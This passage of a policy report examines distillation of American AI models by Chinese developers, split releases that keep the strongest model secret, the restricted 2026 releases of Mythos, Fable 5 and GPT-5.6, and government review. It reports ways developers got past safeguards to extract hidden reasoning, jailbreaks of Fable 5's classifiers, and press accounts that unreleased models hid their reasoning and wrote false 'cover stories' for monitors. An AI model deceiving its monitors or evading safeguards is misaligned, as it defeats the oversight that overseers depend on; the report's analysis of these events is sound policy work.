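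A better reason for caution is that Anthropic published totals and descriptions of its evidence, but not the records outsiders would need to check which company was behind each account. Another is that Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these developers and used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records.

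### Why the size of a campaign does not show what a rival gained

A provider can see the questions its model receives and the answers it gives, but not which answers a rival used for training or how good the rival's model would have been without them. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the rival gained. During one ten-day period, Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. The counts also leave out transcripts that a rival bought.

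Chinese developers also do their own research. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times larger (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). But the three US agencies, quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Determining how much the companies rely on distillation would require training the same model with and without American models' answers, and only the accused companies have the means to do that.

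When Anthropic tested distillation on its own models, it found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a government could not protect a sensitive ability just by blocking questions about it. Anthropic did not publish scores for these tests, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

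Some of the best outside evidence that copying has been valuable is a delay at Z.AI, which planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. But this is one anonymous account of one delay, and large models often run late for other reasons. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers, so any later delays could have either cause.

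### How many months behind

To measure a lead, researchers usually record when a leading model first reached a certain score and count the months until a rival matched it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used several versions of this method:

- In November 2024 it compared models on individual benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.
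- In October 2025 it combined many benchmarks into a single scale and estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average.
- In January 2026 it used the same scale to compare countries. Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap had varied between 4 and 14 months.

The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups. The open-weight models include American ones such as Meta's Llama, while the Chinese models include some whose weights are private. Results on a single benchmark also vary more than an average of many. All three estimates predate the large campaigns of summer 2026 and the November chip rule, so they are a better guide to how long past leads lasted than to the current gap.

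These figures start from a model's release, so they leave out the months when only the developer had it and nobody could distill it through a public service. A model that stayed secret might therefore keep its lead longer than these averages suggest, although rivals would still advance through their own research.

The lag in real use can differ considerably from the lag on benchmarks. Most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas customers ask for long, untidy pieces of work. A student model may do well on tasks that resemble its training examples and worse on unfamiliar ones. Kratsios made a similar distinction when he warned that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

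Moonshot and DeepSeek have used Claude to answer their own customers, so anyone who judged their models through those services may sometimes have been judging Claude, which would make the gap look too small. Testers can avoid this by running the model themselves if the developer has published the weights.

A country also needs chips to run a model. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. The same shortage would limit how many customers it could serve. A shortage would matter much less to an intelligence agency that needed only a few copies of a model, so a lead in everyday commercial use may be a poor guide to how long a government can keep a dangerous ability to itself.

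### Regional blocks, bans and identity checks

Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers did not keep Chinese developers out, because proxy services could open accounts that appeared to be in other countries. Most of the 5,380 accounts that carried Moonshot's customer requests seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. Banning specific accounts was not much more effective. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

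Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a set of accounts and ban all the accounts at once. It can also require users to prove their identity if they show signs of reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This should make thousands of false accounts more expensive to run. It is less useful when a proxy service has stolen a real company's login details, since that company might pass the check.

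Other defenses try to make the answers less useful for copying. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, but some developers still found ways to recover the full version. One tested different wordings in more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic later stopped new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning.

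Safeguards against copying had their clearest success in protecting a single ability. Z.AI tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Moonshot reportedly also turned to other companies' models in November, using Google's and Meta's as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). One company's defenses are therefore much less effective if its competitors sell a nearly equal model with weaker safeguards.

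The agencies' advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that any customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are open only to a short list of approved users. It can only report attempts it noticed, but the lack of reports fits the rest of the evidence. Developers who could get around the rules on the public models apparently did not reach these two.

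### Answers that contain export-controlled information

A public model's answers to an honest customer can also violate export rules. US export controls cover technical information as well as goods. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply to information for designing, making or repairing weapons, among other things. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations apply to technology for many products with both civilian and military uses. Sending such information abroad may require a license. Revealing it to a foreign citizen in the United States, known as a "deemed export", may also require one, though permanent residents are generally exempt.

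Suppose an engineer in Germany asks an American model how to improve an infrared sensor, and the answer includes an export-controlled manufacturing method. The company that runs the model may have exported that method without a license, even though none of its staff saw the answer.

Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public, which should cover most of what a model learned from open websites. The exemption helps less if the developer trained the model on a manufacturer's private files. It is also unclear whether the exemption applies when a model combines public facts into a working design that nobody has published, which stronger models are more likely to do. A similar question arose in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*.

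The same answer may be lawful to give an American and unlawful to give a foreign colleague at the next desk, so neither a filter that checks only the text nor a regional block would solve this. The company would have to check citizenship or immigration status before answering questions on controlled subjects, or refuse those questions for everyone. Classifying the weights would not remove the problem, because users would still get the information from the answers. Officials who wanted to keep a classified model on public sale would need to decide which technical subjects it could discuss with which users.

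## Proposals to keep the best model secret and release an older or smaller one

Keeping the strongest model secret and releasing an older or smaller one would limit what rivals can learn from public access. Few people have proposed exactly this as government policy. The idea mostly appears in broader plans for a national AI project, or in forecasts of what AI companies will do for their own reasons.

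### A national project

The best-known plan comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be leading a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay in the private sector, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they build weapons for the Pentagon.

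In Aschenbrenner's plan, the newest model and the methods behind it are secret, and the government permanently reserves the military uses for itself. Companies could develop civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", as Boeing did when it used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner. In a side note, he expects developers to publish the weights of models a couple of years behind the newest, so that the benefits spread.

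In November 2024, all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a Pentagon "DX rating" to move orders for the project's supplies to the front of suppliers' queues. The recommendation does not specify which model would be secret or what the public would get. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests secrecy, but the proposals concern money and supplies. The contracts might still give the government the ownership or control it needs to classify a model.

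*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing parts could have Chinese surveillance or sabotage tools inside its data centers. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A secret project would therefore have to wait for trusted equipment or accept a risk to the model it was meant to protect.

### Gradual government control

Other analysts doubt that the government will take over the AI industry, because the leading companies are enormous and their models are tied into the rest of their business. They expect officials to tighten control gradually. The government might place staff inside companies, set security rules, approve important customers or attach conditions to contracts. No model would have to be formally secret. Approved customers would get the strongest model, while everyone else would use a weaker one or wait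 for access.

Events in 2026 have looked more like this than like a merger. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of a CNBC story, reported that the administration had started choosing which companies and agencies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The story relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

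### Companies that gain more from using a model than from selling it

A company might also keep its best model to itself without a government order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). A model that good at research could help its owner build the next one, and selling it would give competitors the same help.

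For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing capacity. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, so using the same chips to serve customers would be wasteful.

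The researchers also gave reasons to expect public release. Ten pointed to financial pressure. One of them, a startup founder, said AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show growing revenue. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are a better guide to the reasons on each side than to how many researchers hold each view.

Several participants expected a compromise in which companies sell weaker versions of their models. One thought a company would train a large model, keep it secret because it was expensive to run and easy to copy from, and distill it into the cheaper models that customers use.

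*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November 2026, employees at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models. Their main worry was that nobody could control the models reliably, rather than that China would copy them. Outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics, or from the models' results alone. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and other mathematicians can study the proof without having the model.

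### How long to wait before releasing

A simple model shows when a split release could protect a lead and still leave the company with something special to sell. It is an illustration, not a forecast. A company finishes its secret model in month 0 and later releases the same model to the public. Three numbers matter:

- *r* is the number of months rivals need to match the secret model through their own research.
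- *L* is the number of months the company waits before releasing it.
- *d* is the number of months rivals need to copy it after the release.

Rivals catch up by whichever route is faster:

secret lead = the smaller of *r* and *L* + *d*

The release shortens the lead if *L* + *d* is less than *r*. Customers can buy an equal model elsewhere from month *r*, so the product is unique only if *L* is less than *r*. To keep the full lead and still sell something unique, the company must choose a delay in this range:

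*r* − *d* ≤ *L* < *r*

Suppose rivals would match the model on their own in month 8 (*r* = 8) but could copy it within 3 months of its release (*d* = 3). The company should then release it between months 5 and 8. If it released the model in month 2, rivals would catch up in month 5, three months early. By month 9, the model would no longer offer anything new. Month 5 is the best choice because it gives the company three months as the only seller. The company can't get more than *d* months without giving up part of its lead, so a model that is easy to copy earns less even with perfect timing.

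The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumptions | Earliest release that does not shorten the lead | When customers can buy an equal product elsewhere | Months of unique sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 8, *d* = 3 | month 5 | month 8 | 3 |
| Copying takes 6 months | month 2 | month 8 | 6 |
| Rivals need only 4 months on their own | month 1 | month 4 | 3 |
| A domestic rival releases an equal model in month 6 | month 5 | month 6 | 1 |
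| A domestic rival releases an equal model in month 4 | month 4 | month 4 | 0 |
| The public version is 2 months behind the secret one in ability | month 3 | month 6 | 3 |

A domestic rival with no duty of secrecy takes customers from the first company and gives foreign developers another model to copy. If the rival releases an equal model in month 4, foreign developers can copy it by month 7, and the secret lead shrinks from eight months to seven whatever the first company does. If the rival publishes its weights, foreign developers can download them at once, and the lead ends in month 4. In the example, the window closes completely once the domestic rival is at least three months ahead of the foreign developers.

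A government would therefore have to bind every leading American developer, including those that publish weights. Current policy does not go that far, since the White House's plan for reviewing advanced models exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Meta made a commercial split release in October 2026, when it launched a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the customers Meta would need for the closed one.

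A student model usually falls short of its teacher, so rivals need extra months of their own research to close the gap, which lets the company release sooner. If those months raise *d* from 3 to 6, the company can release any time from month 2. If *d* reaches 8, it can release immediately. But a government that mainly fears one ability, such as hacking, may need a different measure, because rivals might copy that ability much sooner than the whole model.

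Releasing a weaker model makes the release window start and end earlier, but doesn't lengthen it. Suppose the public version is two months behind the secret one in ability and rivals improve at a steady rate. Rivals who copy the public version still need two months of research to reach the secret one, so the company can release two months sooner. But rivals also match the weaker product on their own two months sooner. If the public version were five months behind, the company could release it on the day it finished the secret one.

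Short delays are already normal. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release. Aschenbrenner mentions a much longer delay of a couple of years. That might work with the two-year lead he hopes for. But with an eight-month lead, the public would get a model that foreign developers had matched 16 months earlier, and many customers would use the foreign one instead.

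The hardest number to know in advance is *r*, because rivals have unreleased models too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones in September, but *r* could be longer, because that lag is measured from public release. A company might assume *r* is 8 and release in month 5. If *r* is really 5, it gets no unique sales. If *r* is really 12, the release lets rivals catch up in month 8, four months earlier than they otherwise would.

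### What the public version reveals about the secret one

A distilled version of the secret model does not contain its weights, so a thief who stole every public copy could not rebuild the original. The company could run the distilled version in ordinary data centers with uncleared staff.

Distillation also avoids the problem of outbound data, because the public's answers no longer come out of the guarded network. The company could train the student inside that network and take out only the finished model. A student with 70 billion one-byte weights would fill 70 gigabytes. Even under a data limit that made the trillion-weight model take a year to copy out, the student would take less than four weeks.

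The student still gives rivals some information. The secret model can presumably do at least what its student can, so a sudden improvement in the student would suggest that the secret model had improved too. Thiergart and colleagues want a protected model's outputs guarded as well, and the student is distilled from those outputs. Rivals who distilled the student in turn would get part of the secret model's skill. They could not get abilities the student never learned, but Anthropic found that dangerous abilities can carry over from training material that barely touches on them, so the company may have trouble controlling what the student learns.

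A small public version might also reveal the secret model's weaknesses. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring large developers to publish small models, distilled from their largest private ones, for the public to study and use. They argue that methods for making small models safe, and for understanding how they work inside, carry over to the large ones. If so, a foreign intelligence service could use the small model to find ways of tricking the large one. This would matter less if the service could not send the large model prompts.

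Releasing a restricted version of the secret model may protect it much less than releasing an older or smaller one. If the company sells the secret model behind filters that block certain requests, every public replica contains the full secret weights. A thief could steal them from any replica, and a user who gets past the filters can use the hidden abilities. The filters reduce misuse, but they don't reduce the number of secret copies the company has to guard.

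An older model has different weights from the newer one, but the two may share an architecture and much of their training method. Anyone who stole the older model could learn about the architecture and training method, and could train the model further.

If the secret model were classified, officials would also have to decide that the student model trained from it was unclassified before releasing it. Because the student would be derived from classified material, the classification guide would need to say which information from the secret model could go into a public product.

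### Less outside testing

Millions of users find faults that a company's own staff miss. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may test internal models less systematically than public ones and give them fewer safeguards, and so discover problems only after something goes wrong. It calls this speculative because outsiders know little about how companies manage these models. Later events support the concern. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

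One reply is that companies can report on their internal models without releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that governments and the public have a strong interest in knowing how much freedom these models have and what controls apply to them. It also warns that outsiders may find it especially hard to judge what an unreleased model can do, and therefore how much harm a thief could do with it. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favored some form of transparency.

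Classification would make it harder for outsiders to examine a withheld model. A company can publish a report on a model it has chosen not to sell, but if the model is classified, it might have to limit the report to cleared officials. Cleared outside testers could help, though they would be far fewer than the researchers who examine a public model. Releasing a smaller version would let more people look for faults that both models share, but not for faults that appear only in the larger one.

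### Concentrated power

A secret model could give a few people abilities that nobody else has. One former AI company researcher told Field and colleagues that the first organization to automate AI research might gain permanent control over the technology's future.

Aschenbrenner replies that company executives would otherwise hold this power, and that a government at least has courts, laws and a military chain of command that have long restrained it. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, so the essay suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials this time. It also proposes a close alliance with other democracies, partly as a check on American power.

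This is a reasonable argument against leaving a secret model with one company, but it is less convincing as an argument for secrecy, because judges, legislators and allies can't restrain the use of a model they know little about. Aschenbrenner objects to wider release because he thinks publishing everything would give superintelligence to China and new weapons to terrorists. But there are options between publishing the weights and keeping the model in one project. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race* proposes requiring a company that uses a model internally to serve it to researchers at rival companies too. This would spread the advantage and bring in expert testers, but it would also let many more people copy the model's abilities.

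### Users left behind

Customers of a split release would know that there was a better model they could not use. For many of them the difference would be small. Mozilla finds that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The loss would be larger for people with long or difficult work, such as scientists and engineers.

The model's owner could do some of that work and share the results, but it would not know every field well enough to tell which problems were worth solving. A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that AI companies have far less expertise outside AI than their customers do, which gives the companies a strong reason to sell access.

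If a foreign state built or stole a model with similar hacking skills, hospitals, banks and power companies would face attacks without having been able to use the secret model to find and fix their own security flaws. The usual remedy is to give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. That shortens the wait for those organizations, but adds people and systems through which the model's abilities could leak.

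## The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted their best models for a time, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the government asked or ordered them to. These releases are the closest we have so far to trials of a split release. The government did not classify any weights, so they provide useful evidence about restricting access but little about guarding secret weights.

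### Mythos Preview and its selected users

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public because it was worried about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

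Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join and reported that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

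For two months, a small group used the strongest Claude model, Mythos Preview, while the public used weaker ones. But Anthropic hid very little about the model. It published test scores and examples of flaws the model had found, so a foreign government could learn what the model could do without being able to use it. Anthropic also offered it to partners through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so copies of the weights were probably stored in several companies' data centers.

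Mythos Preview's lead over other American models was short. On June 26, 80 days after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark while producing about a third as many tokens. This was only one benchmark, and OpenAI chose it. Still, if a domestic rival catches up within three months, a company that delays a release has little time to profit from it.

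### One set of weights behind two products

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two models have the same underlying weights, according to the system card, the technical document that accompanied the release (Anthropic, 2026).

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in the software around the model. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers involving hacking, most biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier models. When a classifier flags something in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and that in the rest Fable 5 was effectively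 as good as Mythos 5.

Anthropic was therefore restricting certain abilities while copying the full weights to every server that ran Fable 5. Anyone who stole a copy would have Mythos 5 without the filters. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this.

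To classify the weights of Mythos Preview in April, officials would have had to secure the servers that ran it for about 50 organizations. Classifying the weights of Mythos 5 in June would have meant securing all the servers behind its public service.

The filters held up fairly well. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic used the same arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In October it opened three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

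### The directive of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

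The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce regularly sends such private letters to companies that export chips, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

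Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the directive kept foreigners from using a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

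The directive applied to use of the models, not only to their weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign staff. Anthropic solved the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, rather than by guarding the weights.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could approve its few users.

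### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. After it showed the government its plans and the model's abilities, officials asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group was around 20 companies. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, and said no American company had launched a frontier model this way before.

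The limit covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a mid-range version; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, at half the price. For much ordinary work, then, the restriction on Terra kept people from a lower price more than from a new ability. Officials may have been thinking of hacking, where OpenAI reported strong improvements in all three versions.

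OpenAI complied but said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| Restricted model | What the public could still use | How long the restriction lasted | What ended it |
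|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Weaker Claude models | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | New safeguards |
| Fable 5 | Older Claude models | 19 days | A new classifier and the end of export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 and older models | 13 days | Government approval |

### An unpublished framework for early review

These decisions came before the government had finished the early-review framework that the June 2 executive order required. The White House said it met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

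The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce key documents. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists several things outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether a company may share a reviewed model with other governments.

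The June cases give some idea of how review works in practice. A company shows a model to officials before launch, and they may ask the company to limit the first users or strengthen the safeguards. The company then waits for their approval before releasing the model widely. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for tests and research.

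### Whether this amounts to licensing

The executive order says that its framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. The International Center for Law & Economics welcomed this on the day of the order, but its *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that voluntary review could still become de facto gatekeeping that favors established companies.

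By the end of the month, some critics thought a licensing system had emerged. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement involuntary licensing and argued that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials' statements sometimes support this view. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

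OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's best models off the market. It could legally have refused, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the limited release as voluntary, in contrast to the order that Anthropic had to obey. Given the timing, though, it is hard to call the decision a free choice. For these two companies, approval worked much like a license, although a company that applies for an ordinary license can usually read the requirements and appeal a refusal.

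In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, a startup founder, pointed out that companies could game the benchmarks that such rules would need. Secret tests of the kind the executive order requires would make gaming harder. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the passing score and a deadline for their decision.

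### Withholding for safety and withholding for secrecy

A company withholds a model for safety because it worries about what users might do with it or what the model might do by itself, while a government withholds one for secrecy to keep it from a rival. The two restrictions can look identical to a customer, but they end for different reasons. Better safeguards can make a model safe enough to release, but they do not make it less valuable to a rival, so a secrecy restriction would normally last until rivals had caught up.

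By this standard, the restrictions of 2026 were mostly about safety. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models as strong as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had better safeguards, and it did so in June. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

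The June directive is harder to categorize. It sorted people by nationality, as a secrecy rule would, but the government objected to a jailbreak. Nationality is a poor test for that problem, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

Two of Fable 5's classifiers, those for distillation and frontier model development, are closer to secrecy. They are meant to keep other developers from learning too much from the model, even when the people using it intend no harm. Anthropic justifies both on safety grounds, because a rival might build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

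### How fast the restrictions worked and who paid for them

Anthropic turned off both models within hours of the letter. A government can evidently stop public use of a closed model quickly if the company cooperates. But the company cannot take back answers it has already sent. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the order, and earlier in the year MiniMax had needed only 24 hours to switch its copying to a new Claude model.

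Restoring access took much longer, and American customers lost the models along with the foreigners named in the order. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Those who used it for simple questions could easily switch to an older model, but companies with large projects lost more. The payments company Stripe had reported that in early testing, Fable 5 finished a change to a huge program in one day that would have taken a team more than two months.

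Some problems continued after the models returned. The new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also requires business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. It introduced this policy at launch and admits that the policy hurts it with customers. The companies also lost sales because of the restrictions.

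Allies waited longer than Americans for Mythos 5. The June 26 approval covered only US organizations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. As Anthropic described it, the directive made no exception for allied governments. Read literally, it would have shut out the British institute that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

The nationality rule was the hardest part to enforce. After the directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. A provider could ask its own subscribers for passports, but it would have more trouble checking the thousands of employees or members of the public who send questions through a business customer's software. The government lifted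 its controls before Anthropic had to build nationality checks, so nobody found out whether they would work.

A nationality rule also affects the people who build the model. Rozenshtein warns that it could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Classification would go further, because American staff would need clearances too. Neither company had to clear its technicians or move its servers into approved buildings in 2026, so the trials don't show what those steps would cost. They were also too short to show whether a company could keep serving the public for years while its best model stayed secret.

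### Stronger models that stay inside the companies

Both companies also have models that the public has never used. In August, Anthropic disclosed one that it called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff used both heavily for coding, tasks carried out by agents, and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. It said that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, and did not give safety or secrecy as the reason.

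By November the gap had apparently grown. Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In the staff debate over keeping future models internal, some people said the companies should stop training new ones.

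If the companies do keep their best models internal, the public will get weaker versions, much as it would under a government's split release. The companies' motive would still be safety, and the staff who use the models would not need security clearances. An internal model is easier to guard than a public one because it needs fewer copies and its answers mostly stay inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

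Keeping the existence of such a model secret is harder. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills, and their accounts gave any foreign intelligence service a rough idea of how far ahead the hidden models were. Under classification, cleared employees could face prosecution for revealing secret details. That would probably discourage some of them, but it would also discourage employees who wanted to warn the public that a model was dangerous.

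## Commercial models inside classified government networks

The US government already runs copies of several companies' commercial models, some adapted for government use, on networks that only cleared staff can access. The companies continue to serve the public as before.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

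In May, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet, so OpenAI could not send the weights electronically.

At first, scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. Vox reports that in August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that it could also support weapons work. The move changed who could use the machine and which data they could give it, but did not require different weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats among the new subjects.

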